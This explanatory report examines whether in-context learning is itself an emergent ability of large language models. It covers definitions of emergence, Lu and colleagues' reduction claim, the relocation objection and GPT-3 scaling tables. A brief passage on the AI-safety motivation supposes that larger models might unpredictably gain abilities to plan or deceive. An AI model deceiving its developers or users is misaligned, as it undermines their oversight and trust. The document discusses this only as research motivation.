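# Is in-context learning itself an emergent ability? The relocation objection to explaining emergence away

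## Background: emergent abilities, in-context learning and instruction tuning

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Larger models predict text better than smaller ones and can do some tasks that smaller ones can't. In 2022 researchers, most of them at Google, called such abilities "emergent". In-context learning (ICL) was already well known by then. In ICL, a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without further training. Some researchers now explain emergent abilities as products of ICL, and others reply that ICL is itself emergent. They disagree partly because both sides use words that have more than one meaning.

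### Parameters, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network whose parameters, also called weights, are numbers adjusted during training. At each training step, the network predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program then shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. A model that has had only this kind of training is called a base model.

The prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. Researchers average this loss over many tokens. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss.

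Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate it at about six operations per parameter per training token, or C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

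Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. When neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, loss is proportional to N raised to the power −0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N reduces the loss by about 5%. Similar laws hold for data and compute. Researchers can therefore use the losses of a few small models to forecast the loss of a much larger one. Emergent abilities attracted attention because they seemed to break this regularity.

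### Two conditions in one definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. When performance is plotted against model size, it stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance.

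The definition contains two conditions. The ability must be absent in small models, and its appearance must not be predictable by extrapolating from them. Wei and colleagues join these conditions with the word "thus", but the second doesn't follow from the first. A child who grows six centimetres a year may be unable to reach a shelf at eight and able to reach it at ten, and anyone who had measured the child's growth could have predicted the year. Reaching the shelf therefore meets the first condition but not the second.

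The second condition also depends on how the forecaster extrapolates. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier work on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. A forecaster who had seen only the two smaller models, and who added the same number of percentage points for each doubling of parameters, would have predicted about 30 percent for the largest. But accuracy had also grown eightfold in little more than one doubling, and a forecaster who extended that ratio would have expected the largest model to be close to perfect. The scoring rule matters too, since some rules can make steady progress look like a jump.

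Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that most of about a hundred surveyed papers equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of an ability as data or model size increases. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition creates the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent.

The statement that in-context learning (ICL) "emerges with scale" may mean that small models lack it and large ones have it, or that no one could have predicted its arrival from small models. If ICL rose slowly and regularly from nothing as models grew, the first claim would be true and the second false. Berti and colleagues point out that ICL need not improve abruptly, unlike emergent abilities as defined in 2022.

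Wei and colleagues apply the word "emergent" to techniques as well as tasks. They call a way of prompting or training a model emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Instruction following is one of the techniques they list.

### Prompts with and without examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguishes prompts by the number of worked examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, which was as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. The prompts below show the three kinds for the task of picking the largest of three numbers. The correct continuation is 88 each time.

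```
ZERO-SHOT
Give the largest number in the list.
19, 81, 88:

ONE-SHOT
Give the largest number in the list.
85, 24, 63: 85
19, 81, 88:

FEW-SHOT
Give the largest number in the list.
85, 24, 63: 85
29, 47, 79: 79
59, 77, 41: 77
19, 81, 88:
```

The number lists come from Copain, a test of ICL that Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) introduced in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. Copain omits the instruction, so the model must infer the task from the examples alone. The first example fits at least two rules, "give the largest number" and "give the first number". The second example excludes the latter.

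*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) formally defines in-context learning as a procedure in which a model with fixed weights receives a query x and a context C, which contains the examples and perhaps an instruction. The prediction is the candidate answer that scores highest given both. Going from zero-shot to few-shot therefore changes only C, not the model. Elsewhere in machine learning, "few-shot learning" usually means adjusting the weights on a handful of examples.

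Instruction tuning, unlike in-context learning, changes the model's weights. It is further training on requests paired with good responses, meant to get the model to carry out a task when simply asked. A base model may not do this because it continues text, and in the text it learned from, a request is not always followed by an answer. Given "Translate this sentence into French", it may well write a second exercise, as a textbook would.

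Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described FLAN, an early and much-cited example of instruction tuning, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took a base model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, sorted the datasets into twelve types of task, and wrote ten templates for each dataset, most of them phrasing its task as an instruction. To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they trained it on all but one type of task and tested it on the one left out. Without any examples in the prompt, FLAN did better than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. A model trained on the same data without the instructions did substantially worse on new types of task, so practice on many tasks was not enough to produce FLAN's result. Instruction tuning helped less on seven common-sense and pronoun-resolution tasks, where FLAN beat its own base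 model on only three. Most of these tasks already had the form of finishing a sentence, and an instruction adds little when the text already makes plain what should come next.

### Two measures of in-context learning

One way to measure ICL is the few-shot gain, which is a model's accuracy on a task with examples in the prompt minus its accuracy without them. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, with no examples and 71.2 percent with several, a gain of about 7 points. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, its accuracy rose from 14.4 to 41.5 percent, a gain of about 27 points and about four times as large. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3, and that the examples helped it adapt. The few-shot gain therefore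 depends on both the model and the task, and there is more room for it when accuracy without examples is low.

The other measure requires no task. It uses the fact that later tokens in a long text are easier to predict than earlier ones, because more context precedes them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compare the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. They call the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary. By token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear, and token 500 is close to the end of their 512-token texts. The paper is inconsistent about the order of subtraction, so this report always defines the token-position score as the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. A higher score means more use of context. A score of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability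 given to the correct token is about one and a half times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

The two measures can come apart. Take two invented models, and let the task be the one above, with three numbers to choose from and a guessing rate of 33 percent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at token 50 | 3.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Loss at token 500 | 2.6 nats | 2.0 nats |
| **Token-position score** | **0.4 nats** | **0.4 nats** |
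| Accuracy without examples | 34% | 36% |
| Accuracy with examples | 38% | 84% |
| **Few-shot gain** | **4 points** | **48 points** |

Suppose that both models make good use of names and phrases that recur in a text, and that this accounts for nearly all of the 0.4 nats. Model B can also work out a rule from a list of examples. Ordinary prose seldom requires this skill, so it hardly affects an average over such text. Someone with only the token-position scores would conclude that the two models are equally good at ICL.

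Results from real models are a reason to take this seriously. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) switched off selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, in twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Removing one group of heads seriously reduced few-shot accuracy but had little effect on the token-position score. A different group showed the opposite pattern. However, the contrast between the groups on the token-position score was absent in the smallest models and shrank again in larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture very different things and recommend that researchers stop calling both ICL.

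Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on Basque text, once with some English mixed in and once without. The two models predicted Basque almost equally well, with perplexities of 3.35 and 3.58, a difference in loss of about 0.07 nats. On Copain, the model trained with some English scored 43.4 percent and the other scored 20.1 percent.

### Four axes along which something can emerge

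An ability emerges if it appears as some quantity increases. That quantity could be the number of parameters, the amount of training compute, the amount of training data, or the number of steps completed within one training run. The first three are measures of scale, and researchers usually study them by comparing different finished models. They study the fourth by comparing copies of one model saved during training.

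Researchers often treat parameters and compute as interchangeable because the two rise together within most model families. All eight models in the GPT-3 series, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, were trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the formula C ≈ 6ND their compute is proportional to their size. A graph of that series cannot show which of the two matters, or what effect changing the data would have.

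When models from different families are compared, the threshold for an ability can be the same in training compute but different in parameters. Wei and colleagues compare two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Gopher rose clearly above guessing at 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla at 70 billion. Both had used about 5 × 10²³ operations in training, so the threshold was the same in compute but four times higher in parameters for Gopher. Training compute alone doesn't determine when an ability appears, however. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another model with 137 billion parameters scored near guessing, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better, despite having fewer parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

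Training steps are the axis most easily confused with the others, because each step also adds data and compute. But the number of parameters stays fixed. In the Basque experiment, the accuracy of the model with English in its training mix rose suddenly by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The model had 7 billion parameters throughout, so the jump doesn't show how smaller or larger models would behave.

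Suppose models of every size acquire a skill abruptly at step 10,000 of a 100,000-step run. A plot of performance against training steps shows a sudden jump, but a plot against parameters, with one point per finished model, is flat because every model has the skill. Now suppose the skill grows gradually during training, but only in models above 10 billion parameters. The jump then appears in the plot against parameters, and the curve within each run is smooth. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) treats these two kinds of abruptness separately. It also describes a hypothesis about why the overall loss curve shows neither: if a model learns many small skills, each suddenly and at a different time, the jumps add up to a smooth curve.

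A jump in ability as training steps increase can also appear as a jump as parameter count increases, but only if small models reach the change later than large ones and training stops before they get there. The finished large models will then have the skill and the finished small ones will lack it, though longer training would remove the difference. Anyone who cites an abrupt change during training as evidence that ICL requires a large model has to show that the timing depends on size in this way, or that small models never reach the change.

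## The claim that emergent abilities are in-context learning, and the objection to it

Many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent showed up in tests where the prompt contained worked examples. A model that passed such a test had both used the examples and done the task. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. Their conclusion, the reduction claim, is that the abilities in question are "not truly emergent" and come from a combination of in-context learning (ICL), memory and knowledge of language. The relocation objection is that ICL itself appears only in large enough models, so the reduction claim moves the emergence to ICL without explaining it away.

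The debate about AI safety gave Lu and colleagues a practical reason for their work. Emergent abilities had become a driving force in that debate, they write, because people took them to be hidden and unpredictable. A developer who can't predict what a larger model will be able to do can't rule out that it will plan or deceive. If these abilities come from in-context learning, a familiar capacity that users direct through their prompts, there is much less reason for this worry. But that holds only if in-context learning is itself predictable, and the relocation objection is that it may not be.

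### Base models without examples

Lu and colleagues tested 20 models from four families (GPT, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), ranging from 60 million to 175 billion parameters. Some were base models and others were instruction-tuned. The models attempted 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier researchers had called emergent, both with no examples in the prompt and with five.

Logical deduction is typical of the tasks at issue. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) give a puzzle about five books on a shelf. The red book is to the right of the grey one, the black is to the left of the blue, the blue is to the left of the grey, and the purple is second from the right. The model has to identify the leftmost book, which is the black one. Bonial and colleagues write that base models can solve such problems when the prompt includes a few solved examples, but fail when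 it contains only the puzzle.

Lu and colleagues hold that only tests without examples in the prompt reveal what a model can do by itself. They argue from an analogy with ordinary training. If a model were trained on many sentence pairs, each labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, and then did well on new pairs, nobody would conclude that it had developed a general power of reasoning that no one had taught it. Examples in a prompt also show a model what to do, so success with them is evidence only of what the model can do when shown.

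The analogy is loose because a large training set can teach a skill from scratch, while five solved bookshelf puzzles contain far too little information to teach deduction to a model that has no trace of it. The puzzles can show what kind of answer the user wants, but most of what the model uses to solve the sixth must have been there before the prompt.

Scoring a base model is awkward because it may give the right answer in unexpected words or bury it in other text. Lu and colleagues used a measure they call BERTScore accuracy, which takes the possible answer closest in meaning to the model's output as the model's choice. They also checked results by hand. Three of Lu's co-authors, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), kept the measure in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* because exact matching would reject correct answers worded differently from the reference. But the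 measure also assigns an answer to output that never addresses the question, and over many questions such output will score close to chance. A chance-level score can therefore mean either that the model's answers were no better than guesses or that it didn't answer the questions.

The most important result comes from testing the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 without examples. Two tasks were clearly emergent, one on the grammar of sentences containing invented words and the other on knowledge of Hindu mythology. Two more were marginal, with scores less than 5 percentage points above chance. On the other tasks that earlier work had called emergent, the ability disappeared when the examples were removed.

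Lu and colleagues explain the two clear exceptions by the abilities they require. The mythology questions require memory, and the invented words require formal linguistic ability, meaning a grasp of how a language is put together. The reduction claim covers only functional abilities, which involve doing something with language, such as reasoning or understanding a social situation. In their summary of the work, Lu and colleagues list "the emergence of linguistic abilities" among the ingredients of their explanation. So they accept that some abilities emerge with scale but deny that reasoning does.

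The experiment shows that base GPT-3 needed examples to display most of these abilities, but not that the abilities came from the examples. Base models don't always treat a bare request as something to answer, so GPT-3 may have been able to do some of these tasks but not have recognised them from the prompt. Its success on the two exceptional tasks shows that it could answer some bare questions. However, a quiz question followed by its answer is a very common kind of text, and a puzzle about shuffled objects is less common, so GPT-3 may have recognised the first kind of request and not the second.

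Berti and colleagues also doubt the result because of its age. They cite later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 96.4 percent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's o3, which got 87.7 percent on PhD-level science questions. Models released since then have gone much further. These scores count against the reduction claim if it means that language models can't reason at all. But they are weak evidence of where the ability comes from, because all these models had extensive further training after pretraining. Researchers would need the base versions to repeat the original test, and companies often don't release them. Lu and colleagues could not test GPT-4 for this reason, but they expected their findings to hold for it.

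### Instruction-tuned models and "implicit" in-context learning

Instruction-tuned models solve many of the same tasks with no examples in the prompt. This is an obvious problem for the claim that emergent abilities are in-context learning, because if in-context learning means learning from examples, it seems to play no part in solving those tasks.

Lu and colleagues propose that instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into whatever internal form in-context learning (ICL) requires, and that the model then uses ICL to do the task. They call this "implicit" ICL, and they call the ordinary kind, with examples in the prompt, "explicit". In their example, a model asked to multiply 920,214 by 2,939 would proceed as if the question came at the end of a list of solved multiplications. They oppose the view that large models have some ability to reason and that instruction tuning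 lets users communicate problems to them effectively.

They add that they don't claim the model literally constructs such a list, and they leave the actual mechanism to future work. They need the disclaimer because the literal version would be close to circular. A model that can fill a list with correct products of large numbers can already multiply. But without the literal version, their theory is only that instruction-tuned models use the same mechanism, still unspecified, that base models use when given examples.

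To test this, Lu and colleagues compared Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters, with GPT-J, a base model with about 6 billion. GPT-J was given examples and Flan-T5-large was not. They count a task as solvable if a model scores above chance on it. They argue that two models this different would be unlikely to solve the same tasks if instruction-tuned models relied on emergent reasoning, but that the overlap should be large if those models use implicit ICL. The overlap was large. In a follow-up with OpenAI's text-davinci models, which are further-trained versions of GPT-3, results agreed on 16 of the 22 tasks.

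Lu and colleagues also argue that their theory fits the known failings of language models, which make up facts and often need carefully worded prompts. They say a model that could really reason would do neither. But people who can reason also misremember things and misunderstand badly worded questions, so these failings don't favour one theory over the other. Lu and colleagues rest another part of their case on simplicity, saying their theory needs only ICL, which everyone already accepts. This doesn't favour their theory either, because the ICL everyone accepts is explicit, and a hidden form that operates without any examples is a new assumption.

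### What the overlap can show

Whether agreement on 16 of 22 tasks is impressive depends heavily on how many tasks each model could solve, because even unrelated models will agree on some tasks by chance. If two unrelated models each have an even chance of solving any given task, they will agree (both succeed or both fail) on 11 of the 22 on average, and on 16 or more only about 3 percent of the time. If each has a three-in-four chance, they will agree on about 14 on average, and on 16 or more about 22 percent of the time.

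Tasks also differ in difficulty. Two language models will tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones however they work internally, just as two students who prepared differently for an exam will tend to get the same questions right. The prediction that emergent reasoning would produce little overlap therefore looks mistaken, and without it the overlap doesn't favor either theory. The overlap is even less informative when a task counts as solved whenever the score exceeds chance, because on a yes-or-no task this treats 58 percent and 98 percent alike.

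Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this more firmly by comparing instruction-tuned models with their own base models, so that each pair had the same pretraining, and by correlating the scores instead of counting successes. They did the instruction tuning themselves, producing 90 models in all from Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). When a base model did well on a task with examples, its instruction-tuned version tended to do well without them, and the correlation was statistically significant. The comparison included six tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, that had not been part of the instruction tuning. Earlier work had classed three of them as emergent. The tuned models solved none of the six that the base models couldn't solve with examples.

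One of their experiments closely imitates implicit ICL. They trained some models to write examples of a task before answering a question about it, then put these examples in the prompt of the base model, which had no instruction tuning. They interpreted the base model's results as a sign that what a model learns from instruction tuning carries over to new tasks. In other experiments, they made the tests harder for both base and instruction-tuned models. Both scored poorly when they translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic, and both got worse when they replaced informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2".

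These results are good evidence that instruction tuning adds few new abilities and mostly makes existing ones easier to use. They are much weaker evidence that the abilities come from ICL, because the view that Lu and colleagues oppose predicts the same correlation. If pretraining gives a model some ability to reason, worked examples are one way to tell it what to do, and instruction tuning lets a plain request do the same. Both methods would then succeed and fail on the same tasks, depending on whether the model has the ability.

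The claim that emergent abilities reduce to in-context learning could mean two things. The model might work out how to do a task from the examples in the prompt, or it might use the examples to draw on an ability it had already learned. On the second reading, the ability itself might still depend on scale, and the claim would explain only how users elicit it.

The later papers lean towards the second reading. Bonial and colleagues write that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, which they call priors, and that examples in the prompt guide a model to the relevant ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that larger scale makes models better at extracting such priors, and they contrast this with emergence. This is a reasonable account of the results, but it attributes the difference between small and large models to an ability to extract priors, and that ability also needs explaining.

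### The relocation objection, premise by premise

The objection appears in several places and nobody has given it a canonical form. It can be set out as follows:

1. The abilities called emergent, apart from those that rest on memory or knowledge of language, result from ICL and instruction following.
2. ICL and instruction following themselves emerge with scale.
3. Explaining one emergent thing by another doesn't remove the emergence.
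4. Therefore the reduction claim moves emergence from many separate tasks to one or two general capacities, and does not remove it.

The objector takes premise 1 from Lu and colleagues and does not have to believe it. Someone who thinks ICL is only a way to access abilities will already reject the reduction claim, so they do not need the rest of the argument.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. Boiling water explains why a kettle's lid rattles and why the rattling starts suddenly, but we then want to know why water boils suddenly at a certain temperature. Explaining emergent abilities as in-context learning is still useful despite the objection, because one general capacity is easier to study and monitor than fourteen unrelated abilities that appear unexpectedly.

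That leaves premise 2, an empirical claim whose meaning depends on the word "emerge". In the strong form of the objection, ICL appears only above some model size, and nobody could have predicted this from the smaller models. If this is true, ICL is emergent as Wei and colleagues define it, and the unpredictability that Lu and colleagues set out to dispel remains. In the weak form, ICL only improves as models grow. Scale still explains why large models solve tasks that small ones can't, because it makes them better at ICL, but none of this has to be sudden or surprising.

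A steady rise in few-shot performance across model sizes would support the weak form and count against the strong one. The weak form also contradicts much less of what Lu and colleagues say, since they accept that ICL improves with scale. But it challenges their conclusion that further increases in model size are unlikely to give models emergent reasoning abilities. If larger models have more powerful ICL, and more powerful ICL solves more reasoning tasks, then larger models will solve more reasoning tasks, whether or not we call that "emergent reasoning".

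In an online forum discussion of the paper's 2023 preprint, one participant stated the objection plainly, replying to the paper's authors that rapid in-context learning is, in some sense, the "main emergent ability" of these models. This is premise 2, but the commenter also doubted it, adding that in-context learning might not require scale at all, because recent work seemed to find something similar in far smaller models with a different design.

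Berti and colleagues' position is also unclear. They say that ICL needn't improve abruptly and describe it as a gradual development. But they end the same discussion by concluding that ICL is a structured capability that "emerges with scale", and their abstract names ICL as one of the emergent abilities that scaling has produced. Their description of ICL as gradual goes against the strong form of the objection, but the other two statements seem to support it.

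A looser definition of emergence, one of several that the survey collects, could reconcile these statements. It counts an ability as emergent if it develops implicitly while a model learns to predict the next token. ICL fits this definition, since nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples in its prompt. But the definition doesn't require scale, so a small model could also have an emergent ability in this sense. If "emerges with scale" means that ICL arises without deliberate training and improves with size, Berti and colleagues hold the weak form of premise 2 and their statements are consistent. They offer no evidence of a threshold in ICL as a whole, and they add that training data variety, architecture and prompt design also contribute to ICL.

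The philosophical paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* rejects the reduction claim on different grounds. It argues that Lu and colleagues never make clear what a "truly" emergent ability would look like. They seem to want an ability that comes only from the model's internal states, not from the prompt. But a trained network does nothing until it receives an input, and at the level of individual neurons, examples, instructions and questions are all patterns of activity. The paper concludes that, whatever the kind of input, the ability still belongs to the network as a whole.

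The complaint about the missing standard is fair, but the rest of the argument is too weak. Lu and colleagues don't need to find examples and questions at the level of neurons, because they can remove the examples and see what changes, and a great deal did change. The argument also differs from the relocation objection, which is that ICL itself needs explaining even if it explains the other abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* denies that ICL is a rival explanation, on the grounds that an example in the prompt is part of how the model works.

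### The authors' reply

Lu and colleagues anticipate the objection in their paper. They say that ICL is not an emergent ability because it is already visible in smaller models, which makes its presence in larger ones predictable. Tayyar Madabushi made a similar point in the forum discussion, writing that the expressive power of ICL seems to increase with scale. On this view, the increase is predictable and gives no reason to expect unknown abilities such as deception or planning to appear later.

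The reply targets the strong form of premise 2. It doesn't refute the weak form, because a capacity that grows predictably with scale still grows with scale. *Large Language Models and Emergence* also emphasises predictability when it summarises the reduction claim, attributing emergent abilities to a "(predictable)" improvement in ICL in larger models. Without that word, the claim would be only that one thing that improves with scale explains several others.

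ICL can be visible in smaller models without being predictable. If it is visible at 7 billion parameters, its presence at 175 billion is no surprise, but it may still have appeared unexpectedly somewhere below 7 billion. Seeing that a capacity exists also isn't enough to forecast how strong it will become. A forecast needs measurements at several sizes that lie on a regular curve. Tayyar Madabushi's remark about increasing expressive power describes such a curve, but the claim that ICL "seems to increase" does not measure it. It is also unclear whether a smooth rise in ICL would make the abilities that depend on it predictable.

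Statements by Lu and several of the same colleagues also make the reply harder to accept as it stands. In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, Lu and colleagues wrote that ICL and instruction following "also emerge" as models grow, which is premise 2 almost word for word. The final abstract doesn't repeat this. They may have been using "emerge" loosely to mean "appear", or they may have changed their minds. Bigoulaeva and colleagues write that a base model can generalise from examples in its prompt if it is "sufficiently large", which implies that some models are too small. In restating the theory, Bonial and colleagues say that ICL becomes more powerful with scale until it reaches a "critical point" at which it can solve particular tasks.

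The last of these is the easiest to reconcile with the reply, because the critical point is a property of the task. ICL could grow steadily, and each task would become solvable once ICL was strong enough for it. "Sufficiently large" is harder to reconcile, though it might refer only to how well the model does.

The most serious difficulty comes from the original paper's second experiment. Lu and colleagues describe Flan-T5-large, with 770 million parameters, as too small for explicit ICL, while GPT-J, with about 6 billion, can do it. By their account, a smaller model lacks explicit ICL and a larger one has it, which is the first of the two conditions in Wei and colleagues' definition. Yet they also explain what Flan-T5-large does without examples as implicit ICL. On their explanation, a model too small to learn from examples in its prompt solves tasks using the mechanism for learning from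 examples.

These claims could be compatible. Small models may already contain the mechanism for ICL but be unable to use it from raw examples alone, and instruction tuning may give them another way to use it. The reply could then be right that the mechanism is present at every size but wrong about explicit ICL, which would need a larger model. This idea is testable, but the comparison between Flan-T5-large and GPT-J doesn't test it. That comparison was meant to establish implicit ICL, so implicit ICL can't also serve as independent evidence that a small model has the mechanism.

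The same comparison is also poor evidence for the relocation objection, because Flan-T5-large and GPT-J differ in much more than size. T5 models have a separate component for reading the input and learn mainly by filling in gaps in a text, whereas GPT-J learns by predicting the next token. Flan-T5-large has also had instruction tuning. Any of these differences might explain why one model can use examples and the other can't. And with only two sizes, we can't tell whether the capacity rises steadily between them or jumps. To distinguish the strong form of premise 2 from the weak one, we would need a series of models that share a design and differ mainly in size, tested on the same tasks with and without examples.

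## Few-shot learning in GPT-3: a sharp jump or steady growth?

The models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series differ mainly in size, and their results are the original evidence that in-context learning (ICL) emerges with scale. Larger models in the series gain more from examples, but this gain mostly grows gradually with size.

### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and ICL draws on many skills stored in a model's parameters, so Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that ICL would show similarly strong gains with scale. To test this, they gave the same tasks to eight base models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, using zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. The few-shot prompts contained 50 examples for arithmetic, 64 for general-knowledge questions and 100 for word puzzles.

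Two graphs in the paper's introduction support the claim that ICL grows with model size. The first plots accuracy against the number of examples for a puzzle in which the model has to remove random symbols from a word, turning "p.l/a!n e t" back into "planet". The curves are steeper for larger models, and Brown and colleagues captioned the graph "Larger models make increasingly efficient use of in-context information". The second graph shows average performance across 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy. According to its caption, zero-shot performance improves steadily with size while few-shot performance rises more rapidly.

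Brown and colleagues are more cautious in the text of the same introduction. For most tasks, they found "relatively smooth scaling" with all three kinds of prompt. The gap between the three often grows with model size, "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are better at learning from context. They call the symbol-removal results particularly striking, and they warn against treating the 42-benchmark average as a rigorous measure. They don't claim a threshold in these passages. "More rapidly" describes a steeper slope, which is compatible with steady growth.

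### What the scores look like at each size

The paper shows the 42-benchmark average only in a graph, but its appendix lists the scores for every task. Forty-two of the tasks, presumably the same ones, are scored by accuracy, and the last column below gives their mean. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy, then few-shot accuracy, in percent.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Symbol removal | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Mean of 42 |
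|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.70 → 2.00 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.00 → 0.11 | 4.15 → 6.96 | 1.77 → 5.46 | 23.2 → 25.2 |
| 350M | 0.65 → 4.10 | 0.10 → 0.45 | 0.00 → 0.28 | 7.61 → 16.3 | 3.20 → 12.6 | 26.5 → 29.2 |
| 760M | 0.70 → 3.50 | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 2.19 | 14.0 → 26.5 | 4.33 → 15.9 | 28.0 → 31.6 |
| 1.3B | 0.85 → 4.50 | 0.10 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 4.18 | 19.7 → 32.1 | 4.63 → 19.6 | 29.2 → 33.6 |
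| 2.7B | 1.10 → 8.90 | 0.10 → 0.75 | 0.05 → 6.61 | 31.3 → 42.3 | 7.92 → 24.8 | 31.0 → 36.8 |
| 6.7B | 2.54 → 11.9 | 0.25 → 0.90 | 0.42 → 11.0 | 38.7 → 51.6 | 7.73 → 27.7 | 32.5 → 38.6 |
| 13B | 15.4 → 55.5 | 1.40 → 8.40 | 0.89 → 27.3 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 8.22 → 33.5 | 34.3 → 43.6 |
| 175B | 76.9 → 100.0 | 34.2 → 80.4 | 8.26 → 67.2 | 64.3 → 71.2 | 14.4 → 41.5 | 42.7 → 57.4 |

Subtracting the first number from the second, before rounding, gives the few-shot gain in percentage points:

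| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Symbol removal | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Mean of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 350M | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| 760M | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| 1.3B | 3.7 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| 2.7B | 7.8 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 16.9 | 5.9 |
| 6.7B | 9.4 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 20.0 | 6.2 |
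| 13B | 40.1 | 7.0 | 26.4 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| 175B | 23.1 | 46.2 | 58.9 | 6.9 | 27.1 | 14.7 |

Few-shot accuracy jumps on both addition tasks. On three-digit sums, it is below 1 percent up to 6.7 billion parameters and reaches 80 percent at 175 billion. Two-digit addition jumps earlier, between 6.7 and 13 billion. On WebQuestions, the gain from examples grows with every increase in model size, from about 4 points to 27. Symbol removal falls between these two patterns. From 760 million parameters upwards, each model gets between 1.6 and 2.5 times as many words right as the next smaller one. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, few-shot accuracy rises from 33.5 to 79.3 percent, but the examples add almost nothing at any size.

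The few-shot gain can also shrink as models grow. On two-digit addition, it drops from 40 points to 23 between the two largest models, because the largest already gets 77 percent right without examples and can't score above 100. On TriviaQA, it drops from 16 points to 7 because the largest model does much better without examples, though its score is still well below 100 percent.

The arithmetic jumps are poor evidence about ICL in particular, even though they look like the best evidence for a threshold. Zero-shot accuracy on three-digit addition also leaps, from 1.4 to 34.2 percent, so something other than the use of examples improved sharply between those two models. It might have been the ability to add, or to recognise a bare sum as a question. The one-shot scores in Brown and colleagues' appendix are also odd if the examples were teaching addition, because the 13-billion-parameter model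 got 73 percent of two-digit sums right with one example but 55.5 percent with fifty. More examples did help on symbol removal, where the 175-billion-parameter model scored 8 percent with none, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with a hundred. This task is therefore better evidence that larger models benefit more from examples in the prompt.

On average, the smallest model barely benefited from examples. Its mean gain was 1.9 points, but this falls to −0.3 without the two tasks on which its zero-shot score was exactly zero. In one of them, WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would give 50 percent, yet all eight models scored zero without examples, so the zeros must reflect a problem with the form of the answers or the scoring. With examples, the models scored between 50 and 55 percent, little better than guessing. This counts as a few-shot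 gain of at least 50 points at every size, even though there is hardly any sign that the models could do the task.

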